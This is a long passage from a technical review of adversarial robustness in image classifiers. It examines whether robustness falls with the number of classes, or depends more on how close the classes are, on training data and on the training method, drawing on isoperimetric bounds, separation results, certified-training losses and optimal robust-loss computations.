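The argument does carry over to the best possible classifiers. The best fine classifier is the one that keeps the largest possible share of images correctly labelled under every change within the budget. Merging its labels gives a coarse classifier that does at least as well on the coarse task, so the best coarse classifier can't be worse than the best fine one. If a network trained on coarse labels is less robust than one trained on fine labels that are then merged, training failed to find a better coarse classifier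 that exists.

### The largest of K random scores

How fast the radius falls depends on where the boundaries are. One case that can be solved exactly is a classifier whose input is K independent draws from the standard normal distribution and whose output is the position of the largest draw. The draws are the scores and each pair of weight vectors is √2 apart, so the radius is the gap between the top two draws divided by √2.

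The average gap has a neat formula. A threshold t lies between the top two draws exactly when one draw is above t and the other K − 1 are below it. The probability of this is K(1 − Φ(t))Φ(t)^(K−1), where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Adding up over all thresholds gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,r=\frac{K}{\sqrt2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\Phi(t)^{K-1}\,\big(1-\Phi(t)\big)\,dt.$$

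In a table from the University of Washington, the largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution has an expected value of 1.539, and the second largest has an expected value of 1.001. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives an integral that covers larger samples.

| Classes (K) | Average top score | Average second score | Average radius | Isoperimetric limit on the average |
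|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.56 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.15 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

Adding classes raises the highest score here, since the largest of a hundred draws is usually larger than the largest of ten. But it raises the second-highest score more, so the gap between them narrows. The average radius halves between two classes and ten, then falls by another third between ten and a hundred.

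The last column gives the limit from the 2018 theorem for equal classes, Kφ(a) − a. (In one line of the proof, Fawzi and colleagues print a² in place of a, which would put the limit for ten classes at 0.11, well below the 0.38 that this classifier reaches.) The classifier reaches the limit with two classes, 80% of it with ten, and 75% with a hundred. For very large K the share approaches 1/√2, or about 71%, so the classifier's radius and the limit eventually shrink at the same rate.

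### Why the limit is out of reach with three or more classes

A class reaches the isoperimetric limit when it has the least boundary possible for its probability. As Milman and Neeman recount, earlier work had shown that only half-spaces do this, apart from differences of probability zero. Two half-spaces that don't overlap must have parallel boundaries and face away from each other. A third would have to face away from both, which is impossible, so three classes can't all reach the limit.

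In 2018, Fawzi and colleagues showed that the limit is exact in a case with two half-spaces. They also wrote that it is exact "more generally" whenever the classifier's regions in the latent space are linearly separable, but this is true for two classes and fails for three. The largest-score classifier is a counterexample. A flat boundary separates every pair of its classes, and its data satisfy the smoothness condition with equality, yet it falls short of the limit at K = 10 and K = 100.

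Milman and Neeman proved that a Gaussian space divided into K parts of given probabilities has the least total boundary when each part contains everything nearest to one of K equidistant points, with the whole pattern shifted to give the right probabilities. With three equally likely parts, three flat boundaries meet at 120 degrees. With K equally likely parts, the regions are exactly those of the largest-score classifier, so the classifier in the table has the least boundary of any classifier with K equally likely classes.

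The total boundary determines how many images a very small change can relabel. With three equal classes and a tiny budget ε, at least about 1.20ε of the images lie within ε of a boundary. The isoperimetric sum gives a lower bound of only 1.09ε, which underestimates that minimum by about a tenth.

This theorem leaves the question open for larger budgets. It concerns ways of dividing up the whole space, but trimming a thin layer from every class leaves regions that no longer touch, and the theorem doesn't establish how fast those regions shrink. A division with the least boundary therefore doesn't necessarily have the largest possible average or median radius.

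The theorem also requires K to be at most one more than the number of dimensions, because no larger set of points can all be the same distance apart. For the 100-dimensional generators in the 2018 experiments, the limit is 101 classes. Milman (2025), in *Multi-Bubble Isoperimetric Problems*, writes that there isn't even a plausible candidate for the best partition when the parts far outnumber the dimensions. A thousand-class problem with 100 latent dimensions is one such case.

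### A bound that seems to go the other way

In 2018, Fawzi and colleagues said the 2016 bounds on attacks within a random subspace show that a classifier is less likely to be fooled when there are more classes. The 2016 proof doesn't support that claim.

Let r be the ordinary robustness radius of an image and r_S the smallest change that works within the subspace. If the image has m pixel values and the subspace has q dimensions, then for a linear classifier

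$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\tfrac{m}{q}}\;r\;\le\;r_S\;\le\;\sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\tfrac{m}{q}}\;r,$$

where ζ₁ and ζ₂ are close to 1 unless q is small. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change about ten times as large. With one random direction, the factor is on the order of √m, or nearly 400 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

The guaranteed probability, 1 − 2(K + 1)δ, covers both inequalities, but K enters the proof through only one of them:

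- The right-hand inequality guarantees that the restricted attack succeeds within a certain distance. To prove it, Fawzi and colleagues need to look at just one rival, the nearest. If the attacker can reach that boundary within the subspace, the label changes. The chance that this fails is the same with three classes or a thousand.
- The left-hand inequality guarantees that nothing smaller works. Any of the rivals might happen to line up unusually well with the random subspace, so the proof has to rule out all of them. It does this with a union bound, which adds up the individual chances of failure. That sum is where K comes from.

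So a larger K weakens the guarantee that the attacker can't do better, but not the guarantee that the attacker succeeds. One would expect an extra class to give the attacker an extra way to do better. The theorem also concerns the ratio of two distances, which stays the same if adding classes halves both.

The 2016 measurements fit this reading because the ratio was almost the same with ten classes as with a thousand. With subspaces of 1% of the dimensions, the average ratio was 1.05 times the predicted √(m/q) for a ten-class MNIST network, 1.10 times for a ten-class CIFAR-10 network, and 1.04 times for two ImageNet networks with a thousand classes.

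Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, apply the same reasoning to random noise. To keep the total chance of a changed label below ε, they limit the chance of switching to each of the K − 1 other classes to ε/(K − 1). Again, a larger K means more ways to fail, and adding up the chances overestimates the total when several of the other classes lie in the same direction.

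### How many regions surround an image

A classifier can assign one label to many separate regions of input space. With enough of these regions, counting labels would badly undercount the boundaries. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) tried to estimate the number of regions.

Fort looked for a single perturbation that, added to many images at once, would give each image its own randomly chosen label. Against a thousand-class ImageNet network with 224 × 224 images, this worked for every image in batches of up to about 160. To turn such results into a count, Fort used a toy model. Suppose N regions surround each image, and a perturbation lands each image in a region with a random label. The chance that one image gets the intended label is 1/K, and the chance that all n images do is (1/K)^n. For a successful perturbation to exist, there must be enough regions to make up for these odds:

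$$N\,(1/K)^n\ge 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\approx K^{\,n_{\max}},$$

where n_max is the largest number of images one perturbation can handle. If n_max is 100, N comes to 10³⁰⁰ with a thousand classes and 10¹⁰⁰ with ten. Fort gives the estimate only as ten to a power on the order of a hundred.

The toy model probably overcounts enormously, because it treats combinations of labels across images as regions around one image. For example, the label near one image might depend only on the first pixel, and near another only on the second, with just two regions around each image. A perturbation added to both images could then produce any of the four combinations of labels, depending on how it changes those two pixels. With n such images, each depending on a different pixel, there would be 2^n combinations but still only two regions around each image.

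A network's input has enough dimensions for every class to have a boundary near each image. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If a network with 1,000 classes were linear around each image, with unrelated weights across images, an attacker could use a single perturbation to set all 999 score gaps for each of 150 images. This would require only one region per class around each image.

Fort's perturbations were also large compared with the usual budget of 8/255, so we couldn't infer the distance to the nearest boundary even from a correct count. In the same work, a network trained on CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled labels was easier to attack in this way than one trained on the real labels. Both networks had ten classes, so K can't explain the difference.

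### Two classifiers for the same two classes

Three years before the general theorem, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved limits for classifiers with two classes. Their main example shows how much the radius can vary when K is fixed. Each image contains one vertical or horizontal line. Images with vertical lines are brighter by a small amount a at every pixel, and those with horizontal lines are darker by the same amount.

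A linear classifier can label every image correctly by adding up the brightness. Its radius is a√m, where m is the number of pixels, which gives 0.10 for a 2 × 2 image with a = 0.05. A quadratic classifier, which multiplies pairs of pixels, can also label every image correctly by detecting the direction of the line, but its radius is 0.71 whatever the value of a.

A shift like this can defeat the boundary-counting argument when someone retrains a model. Neither classifier makes any errors, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either. If training with more classes led the model to rely on the lines instead of the brightness, the radius could rise sevenfold despite the extra rival classes.

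No linear classifier without errors can do better than 0.10 here. For two equally common classes with average images μ₁ and μ₂, the average radius of such a classifier is half the difference between the classes' average scores, divided by the length of its weight vector w:

$$\mathbb{E}\,r=\frac{w\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_2)}{2\|w\|_2}\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2.$$

For a classifier that makes no errors, the limit is half the distance between the two average images, and it loosens in proportion to the error rate. For quadratic classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues derive a similar limit from how the pixels vary together in each class, so two classes can be far apart by this measure even if their average images are nearly the same.

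They saw the same pattern when they trained support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, to tell handwritten 4s from 5s. After they scaled all images to length 1, the average radius was 0.08 for a linear machine, 0.19 for a quadratic one and 0.32 for the most flexible one. The flexible machine was also more accurate, with 0.5% test error against 7.0%. The nearest image of the other digit was 0.72 away on average, so even the most flexible machine's boundary was typically less than halfway to it.

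Fawzi and colleagues left more than two classes for later work, but their linear limit extends to that case when the classifier makes no errors. For any two equally common classes, the difference between their scores is a linear classifier that separates them, and the other classes can only shrink the radius. The average radius over the pair is therefore at most half the distance between their average images. This limit forces both classes to have small average radii when a new class's average image nearly coincides with an existing one's, but it is loose when the new average image is far from all the others.

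## The case that closeness of classes and training matter more than their number

Going from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 raises the number of classes, K, from 10 to 100. It also adds similar classes, such as boy and man, and cuts the training images per class from 5,000 to 500. On the rival view, changes like these cause most of the loss of robustness, and K merely rises at the same time. If so, adding classes that lie far from the old ones, with plenty of training images of each, should reduce robustness only slightly.

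### Robust classifiers for any number of separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that if images from different classes always differ by at least 2r, there is a classifier that labels every image correctly and keeps the right label under any change smaller than r. Both distances are measured in the norm used to limit the attacker's changes.

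The classifier picks the class whose nearest possible image is closest to the input. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. A change smaller than r alters each distance by less than r, so the altered image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

This proof does not depend on K, and the input space has room for a very large number of separated classes. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-sized image can be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, there are 6^3072 possible images, a number with almost 2,400 digits, and any two of them differ by at least 0.2 in l-infinity distance. Even if each image were its own class, the nearest-class rule would give every class a radius of at least 0.1, about three times the usual budget of 8/255.

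### How separated classes escape the 2018 limit

The 2018 theorem's limit on robustness falls as K grows, which seems to conflict with this, but the limit also depends on ω, the cap on how far apart two images can be for a given latent distance.

Because the latent space has no gaps, a generator that produces more than one class must give images of different classes for some latent vectors that are arbitrarily close together. If the classes are 2r apart, the image changes by at least 2r between those vectors, so ω(t) is at least 2r for every t above zero. The theorem permits such an ω. But since even the shortest latent step can then change the image by 2r or more, the rims in the proof have zero width for image changes smaller than 2r, and the theorem guarantees nothing about changes of that size.

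If the generator is smooth apart from these jumps, with ω(t) = 2r + Lt, the limit on the median radius becomes

$$2r + L\,s_K,$$

where s_K is the earlier limit for ω(t) = t. K affects only the second term. With 2r = 0.2 and L = 1, the limit drops from 0.87 for two equal classes to 0.40 for a thousand, and no number of classes takes it below 0.2.

The jump also violates the condition that ω is continuous at zero, which Fawzi and colleagues use to derive that average robustness goes to zero as K grows. They say that generators are non-smooth when they take a class label as input, because they use a different function for each class. If the original labels are correct, the modified classifier in their Theorem 2 is the same as the nearest-class rule. Its in-distribution radius is then at least 2r, so its unconstrained radius is at least r.

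So the two theorems are consistent, and the dispute is about whether real classes have gaps between them. Some surely don't, because boys grow into men gradually, and a set of photographs covering every age would have no gap between the two. Finer labels are more likely to divide a continuum like this one, which makes the number of classes hard to separate from their closeness in practice.

### How far apart real classes are

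Yang and colleagues measured the gaps between classes in four datasets by finding the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. One of the datasets, Restricted ImageNet, is a subset of ImageNet with nine classes.

| Dataset | Classes (K) | Budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
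| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 10 | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 9 | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Once a handful of noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels are removed from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, every distance between classes is more than twice the perturbation budget, as the nearest-class rule requires. SVHN is the closest to the limit, with half the distance at 0.047 and a budget of 0.031.

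Neural networks can also represent such a classifier, at least for the images in these datasets. When Yang and colleagues trained networks on the test images as well as the training images, robust accuracy on the test images was at least 99.9% for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10.

These measurements are weaker evidence about K than they seem. All four datasets have nine or ten classes, and adding classes while keeping the old images can only reduce the smallest distance between classes or leave it unchanged. The test is also easy to pass in the l-infinity norm, because two images are far apart if they differ a lot at a single pixel, and photographs of different scenes nearly always do, whatever their classes. CIFAR-10 would probably pass even with randomly shuffled labels, except for any near-duplicate images that ended up in different classes.

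A robust classifier also doesn't need a gap between every possible pair of images from different classes, because very rare images hardly affect its accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) replaces this requirement with conditions on where most images in each class lie.

Their first result is that robust classification is possible only if the data occupy a tiny part of the input space. If the images are scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, the part of a class's decision region that lies at least ε from the boundary fills at most (1 − ε)^n of the region's volume. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, that is less than one part in ten trillion. If a classifier's error under attack is at most δ, at least one class must have a fraction of at least 1 − δ of its images inside such a small set.

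Extending this to every class makes the result depend on K again. If the classes are equally common, each must have at least a fraction 1 − Kδ of its images in a small set. With 1% error and a hundred classes, that minimum is zero, because all of the errors could fall in one class.

Small sets aren't sufficient, since two classes could occupy the same one. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. For each class k, take a set S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of its images. Enlarge every other class's set by 2ε, and let γ be the largest share of class k that falls inside any of the enlarged sets:

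$$q_k\Big(\bigcup_{j\neq k} S_j^{+2\varepsilon}\Big)\le\gamma \quad\text{for every } k,$$

where q_k is probability within class k. Some classifier then has an error of at most δ + γ under changes of size ε.

The condition covers all K − 1 rivals together, so K can matter here as it does in the boundary-counting argument. Again, rivals that are far away add nothing.

### Eleven classes with different geometry

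If closeness matters more than K, robustness should vary a lot between tasks with the same number of classes. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* includes an experiment that held K at 11 and changed what the classes were:

- For the style task, the classes were ten artistic photo filters plus the unfiltered originals. Two versions of one photograph look alike, while two photographs with the same filter can show completely different things. Distances between classes are therefore often smaller than distances within them.
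- The object task used 11 ImageNet categories, chosen so that clean accuracy would be close to that of the style task.
- For the brightness task, the 256 pixel levels were split into 11 bands. Each image was random noise with every pixel value drawn from one band, so images in different classes were farther apart on average than images in the same class.

Each task used a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, trained from scratch on 1,000 images per class and tested on 50 per class. Under FGSM attacks of increasing strength, the brightness classifier was the most robust and the style classifier the least. Robustness therefore followed the ratio of between-class to within-class distance.

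The brightness result makes sense because neighbouring bands are about 23 levels apart, so an attacker would have to shift every pixel by almost 12 levels, or 0.045, to fool a classifier that used only average brightness. The task also shows why it helps to ignore rare images. The brightest possible image in one band and the darkest in the next differ by a single level, but random noise will practically never produce either.

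The comparison between the three tasks has weaknesses, though. Noise differs from photographs in many ways besides the distance ratio, and the paper infers the order of the ratios from how the datasets were built, without reporting measured values. FGSM is also a weak attack, and 550 test images per task is a small sample. A second comparison avoids the differences between noise and photographs by increasing the overlap between the brightness bands. Robustness fell as the overlap grew, with K still at 11.

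So geometry can change robustness a great deal while the number of classes stays fixed. The number of classes may still matter when the geometry stays fixed, and the same paper found that MNIST classifiers became less robust as the number of digit classes increased.

### A training loss that chases the nearest rival

Training methods can also make the number of classes matter more than it has to. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou et al., 2023) reports an example from certified training, which trains a network so that its predictions come with proofs of robustness.

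Their method computes a guaranteed distance to each rival class. For an image with label y and a rival i, it is

$$\kappa_i=\frac{f_y-f_i}{L_{yi}},$$

where f_y and f_i are the two scores and L_yi is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the gap between them. This has the same form as the exact distance for a linear classifier. The image counts towards certified accuracy if its label is correct and every κ_i is at least as large as the budget ε.

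The older loss for this method applies its robustness penalty only to the closest rival class at each update. Suppose the correct class scores 5.0, two rivals score 4.0 and 3.8, and L_yi is 10 for both. The guaranteed distances are 0.10 and 0.12, both below a budget of 0.14, but the loss penalizes only the first rival. If the next update lowers that rival's score to 3.7 and lets the second's rise to 3.9, the loss switches to the second, and progress against the first may be lost.

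With more classes, the loss can switch between more rivals. During the first 100 passes through the training data, more than 30% of images in Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) had a different top rival, meaning the highest-scoring wrong class, from one pass to the next, compared with about 10% in CIFAR-10 (10 classes). Tiny-ImageNet also has fewer images per class and is harder to learn, so the number of classes may not account for the whole difference.

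Hu and colleagues' replacement, Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA), penalises all rivals at once:

$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{f_y}}{\sum_i e^{\,f_i+\varepsilon_i L_{yi}}},\qquad \varepsilon_i=\min\big(\max(\kappa_i,0),\,\varepsilon\big).$$

If a rival class already outscores the correct class, the added term ε_i is zero and the rival's score enters the loss unchanged, as in ordinary training. If the rival is behind but the budget is large enough to close the gap, the term raises its score to equal the correct class's. In the example, both rivals count as tied with the correct class, so a single update pushes both back. If the gap is too large for the budget to close, the rival stays behind even after the full increase, and the update pushes it back less. The training code treats ε_i as a constant when it computes the update, because f_i would otherwise cancel out.

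Hu and colleagues compared the two losses on the same LiResNet, a deep network they designed so that its Lipschitz constant is easy to bound tightly. They certified accuracy against l2 perturbations of up to 36/255. The last column is certified accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Dataset | Classes (K) | Certified accuracy, old loss → EMMA | Clean accuracy, old loss → EMMA | Certified share of correct images |
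|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 66.2% → 66.3% | 79.6% → 80.4% | 83% → 82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 37.3% → 37.8% | 57.8% → 54.2% | 65% → 70% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 28.8% → 30.0% | 45.8% → 43.6% | 63% → 69% |

On this network, the gain in certified accuracy grows with K, which is consistent with the explanation. (The Tiny-ImageNet result is listed as 30.3% in another table in the paper.) The gains on a plainer convolutional network were less consistent, at 0.4, 1.0 and 0.8 points.

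The last column shows a larger effect. EMMA raised the share of correctly labeled images that could be certified by five or six points with 100 or 200 classes, but made almost no difference with ten. Clean accuracy fell on both of the larger tasks, so some of that rise may come from the network mislabeling images that it could otherwise have labeled correctly but not certified.

The switching problem explains little of the overall gap. Certified accuracy was 37.4 points lower on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 with the old loss, and 36.3 points lower with EMMA. Even with EMMA, certified accuracy fell as Hu and colleagues trained on more of ImageNet's classes.

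### Separated classes can still be hard to learn

The main reply to the separation argument is that it shows only that a robust classifier exists. The nearest-class rule needs every possible image of each class, but a trainer has only a finite sample. Pal and colleagues concede that their own theorem also provides no way, in general, to find the robust classifier.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images and 43.5% on test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not improve the robust test accuracy of ordinary adversarial training. With TRADES, a variant that penalises changes in the network's output, dropout narrowed the gap between training and test from 43 points to 26 and raised robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%.

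Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that the gap can be as large as possible even with two well-separated classes. Each input in their construction is a list of d numbers. The first d − 1 are randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns one of two labels to each combination. The last number is tiny, positive for one label and negative for the other.

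An accurate classifier is easy to learn here, because the sign of the last number gives the label. There is also a perfectly robust classifier, which applies the rule to the other numbers and withstands any change smaller than 1. But an attacker can erase the last number with a tiny change, so a robust learner has to know the rule, and knowing the label of one combination doesn't help predict the label of another.

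With 50,000 training examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, d = 23 is enough to limit every learning method to 50.6% robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules. There are about 4.2 million combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them, so the learner can only guess on the rest. Neither K nor closeness explains this limit, since there are only two classes and their inputs are at least 2 apart.

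Enough data would always solve the problem. Prach and Lampert also show that if a classifier with an l-infinity radius of δ exists, a nearest-neighbour classifier reaches 99% robust accuracy at half that radius with

$$37\,\lceil 1/\delta\rceil^{d}$$

training examples. K is absent from this formula too, but the number is useless in practice. For CIFAR-sized images and δ = 8/255, it has more than 4,600 digits.

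Real images are less extreme, but they share the construction's key feature, which is that faint signals help identify the class. Prach and Lampert ranked the directions in CIFAR-10's pixel space by how much the images vary along them. Removing the top 512 directions left only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on the remainder reached about 85% test accuracy. A robust classifier can't rely on signals that faint, because a small perturbation can wipe them out. When they kept the faint directions and put back only the 16 strongest, an ordinary network reached 86% accuracy and a robust one reached 35%.

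Prach and Lampert's robust networks were large enough to fit the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly, with certificates, but they still did much worse on test images. Each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy, even though they kept total computation the same.

This suggests how much of the apparent effect of K could come from having fewer images per class. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, and at five points per doubling, a tenfold cut means a loss of about 17 points. The LiResNet's certified accuracy was 28.5 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, so scarcer data might account for more than half of the gap. The estimate is crude because it uses a slope measured on different networks and assumes that a network learns nothing about a class from images of other classes. If it does learn something from them, the effect of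 scarcity is smaller.

Hu and colleagues added a million artificial images to each of their three smaller datasets, using a generator trained on the same dataset. Certified accuracy for their largest LiResNet rose from 66.9% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10, from 38.3% to 41.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 30.6% to 33.6% on Tiny-ImageNet. These gains are much larger than those from EMMA, but they left the gaps between the datasets almost unchanged. This fits either view, because a million images is 100,000 per class on CIFAR-10 and only 10,000 on CIFAR-100, the same tenfold difference as before the images were added.

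## How close trained classifiers come to the theoretical limits

The 2018 limit can explain why real classifiers are easy to fool only if they come close to it. Several groups have tried to measure how close they come, and most found a large gap.

### The 2018 measurements

Fawzi and colleagues trained one DCGAN, a GAN built from convolutional layers, on SVHN and another on CIFAR-10, both with d = 100 latent dimensions. They used DeepFool to search for the smallest change that altered each classifier's label on generated images. The table shows how large a change is enough to alter the label for the most fragile quarter of images. Latent distances are relative to the average norm of a latent vector, and image distances are relative to the average norm of an image.

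| Classifier | Test error | Latent space | Generated images only | Any image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SVHN: theoretical limit** | | 0.016 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Two-layer LeNet | 11% | 0.0061 | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.0061 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.0066 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| **CIFAR-10: theoretical limit** | | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
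| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.0030 | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.0036 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

The latent-space limit is the same for both datasets because it depends only on d and the number of classes, K. For ten equal classes, each class begins at a = 1.28 on the bell curve, and the limit t for a quarter of the images solves

$$10\,\big[\Phi(1.28+t)-0.9\big]=0.25.$$

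This gives t = 0.158. The average length of a 100-dimensional latent vector is 9.98, and dividing by it gives 0.016.

The SVHN networks reach about 40% of this limit. The same calculation for a thousand classes gives a limit of 0.0085, which is still above ResNet-101's 0.0066. In the latent space, the limit wouldn't fall below that network's current robustness until there were roughly 50,000 classes.

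The gap is far larger in image space, where any change to the image is allowed. The most robust SVHN network is about 26 times below the limit, and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is 50 times below it. The true gaps may be larger, because DeepFool can miss the smallest change that fools a network.

The image-space limit also depends on an estimate of how smooth the generator is. For each of 100 random latent vectors, Fawzi and colleagues searched for the largest change in the image within a given latent distance, using gradient ascent. They then applied the theorem to most vectors instead of all. For example, at least half of the images have a boundary within a latent distance of 0.36. If steps within that distance change the image by at most η for three quarters of the vectors, then at least a quarter of the images meet both conditions and so have a radius of at most η.

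This estimate can err in either direction. The step that changes the image most is rarely the one that crosses a boundary, which makes the limit too loose. But gradient ascent may miss the largest change, which would make the limit too strict. The sample of 100 vectors is also small.

Much of the image-space gap comes from perturbations that turn a generated image into one the generator can't produce. The three SVHN networks have nearly the same radius among generated images, but LeNet's radius among all images is less than a third of ResNet-101's. The ordinary Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 is about 30 times easier to fool when the attacker isn't limited to generated images. By Theorem 2, giving every input the label of its nearest generated image would reduce that factor to two or less, so the theorem doesn't explain most of this weakness.

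Adversarial training made the Wide ResNet ten times more robust to unrestricted changes, with the number of classes fixed at ten. By comparison, going from two classes to a thousand lowers the theoretical limit on robustness for the most fragile quarter of inputs by a factor of only 3.8.

All of these measurements used ten classes, so none of them tests the effect of the number of classes, K. Fawzi and colleagues say their theory confirms earlier observations, but they cite no source for those observations.

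### Finding the best classifier for a fixed set of images

Another way to find the limit is to compute it directly from a dataset, without the generator. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) computes the lowest robust loss that any classifier could reach on a given set of images. Robust loss is the share of images that a perfect attacker can get mislabelled.

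The method first looks for conflicts, which are sets of two or more images, all from different classes, that the attacker can turn into the same picture. For l2 changes of size ε, two images from different classes conflict when they are at most 2ε apart. Dai and colleagues record these conflicts in what they call a conflict hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two points.

The classifier may choose labels at random. Let q_v be the probability that it labels image v correctly under the worst attack, and let p_v be how common the image is. If a group of images can all become the same picture, the classifier has to divide its probability for that picture among their labels, so their q values sum to at most 1. The best robust accuracy is therefore the solution of a linear program:

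$$\max_{q\ge 0}\ \sum_v p_v q_v \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{v\in e} q_v\le 1 \ \text{ for every conflicting group } e.$$

Some classifier always reaches this value. For any picture, it takes the images that the attacker could have turned into that picture and gives each label a probability equal to the highest q among the images with that label. The images that supply these values form a conflicting group, so the probabilities sum to at most 1, and the classifier can assign any remainder to any label.

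K enters through the size of the groups. Suppose K equally common images, one from each class, can all become the same picture. Their q values sum to at most 1 and each has weight 1/K, so the robust accuracy is at most 1/K and the loss is at least

$$1-\frac1K.$$

The figure is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. A classifier that always gives the same label achieves the same figure.

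The loss can be much lower if the images conflict only in pairs. If three images lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1, any two can meet once the l2 budget reaches 0.5, but all three can meet only once it reaches 0.577. Between those budgets, the classifier can give each image a q of ½ by choosing at random between the two labels wherever two images can meet. The loss is then 50%, and it stays at 50% for any larger K with conflicts only in pairs. A classifier that can't randomise can get only one of the K images right, so its loss is 1 − 1/K even when the images have no common meeting point.

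### Large conflicts have little effect at moderate budgets

Dai and colleagues computed these limits for l2 attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With all ten classes, the full linear program was too large to solve, so they computed lower and upper bounds on the loss instead. For the lower bound, they dropped the constraints that came from large groups of conflicting images. For the upper bound, they looked for a large set of images with no conflicts, to estimate how many a classifier could get right without randomising.

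The two bounds nearly meet up to a budget of about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 3, CIFAR-10 had about 3 million conflicting groups of three images and 10 million of four, but including them didn't change the computed loss. A group of three can change the loss only if the pairwise constraints let its q values sum to more than 1, for example when all three are ½. Such values were rare at small budgets. In the three-class tests, groups of three began to affect the loss only once it exceeded about 40%.

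The 1 − 1/K case is possible in theory but has little effect on these datasets until the budget is very large. Most of the loss comes from a few pairs of similar classes. On MNIST, the digit pairs 4/9 and 7/9 had by far the highest losses at a budget of 3. On CIFAR-10, bird and deer had the highest loss at a budget of 4, followed by frog paired with each of them. Most of the 45 pairs of classes contributed little, which fits the view that how close the classes are matters more than how many there are.

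García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, derived the same kind of limit from the attacker's side. They treat each class as a distribution of probability that the attacker can move by up to the perturbation budget. The attacker tries to move different classes onto the same points, because the classifier can correctly label at most the probability of the largest class at each point. The best possible robust accuracy is the total probability that can still be labeled correctly after the most damaging overlap. This version also covers continuous distributions, whereas Dai and colleagues' program needs a finite list of images.

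In a follow-up, *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) tested how much ignoring large groups changes the calculated loss. The change can be large. If ten equally common images from ten classes can all be perturbed into the same image, counting only pairs gives a loss of 50% instead of 90%. But with 100 images from each class of MNIST and CIFAR-10, counting only pairs gave almost the same results as counting groups of up to three until the loss reached about 30%. On a smaller problem with four classes and 50 images of each, they could also solve the full program, which includes groups of every size. Counting only pairs nearly always gave the same answer as the full program up to a loss of about 30%.

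Larger groups mattered more for l-infinity attacks, probably because the pictures within an l-infinity budget of an image form a box. If every two boxes in a group overlap, all of them share a point, so three images can't conflict in pairs without also conflicting as a group.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) notes that all of this earlier multiclass work measures performance only by counting errors, and extends the approach to other loss functions.

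### Training falls far short of the optimum

Dai and colleagues compared trained networks with the optimum on three-class problems that they could solve exactly, with 1,000 images per class. The classes were the digits 1, 4 and 7 from MNIST, and planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. They trained the networks with TRADES, which did better than standard adversarial training, and attacked them with one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD.

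On CIFAR-10, the network's loss stayed near 0.6 at a budget where the optimum was close to 0. Guessing at random among three classes gives 0.67, so the network had learned very little. It also performed this badly on its training images, so a lack of data can't explain the result. Larger networks helped only at a budget of 1, the smallest in that comparison. Removing the images that even the optimal classifier would get wrong raised the loss from 0.57 to 0.64 at a budget of 3.

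The gap was also large with all ten classes. For networks with proofs of robustness, the best published CIFAR-10 results had a loss of 0.6 at a budget of 1 and 0.8 at a budget of 2, while the optimum was 0 for both. Those losses overstate the gap somewhat because they count an image as lost whenever the proof fails.

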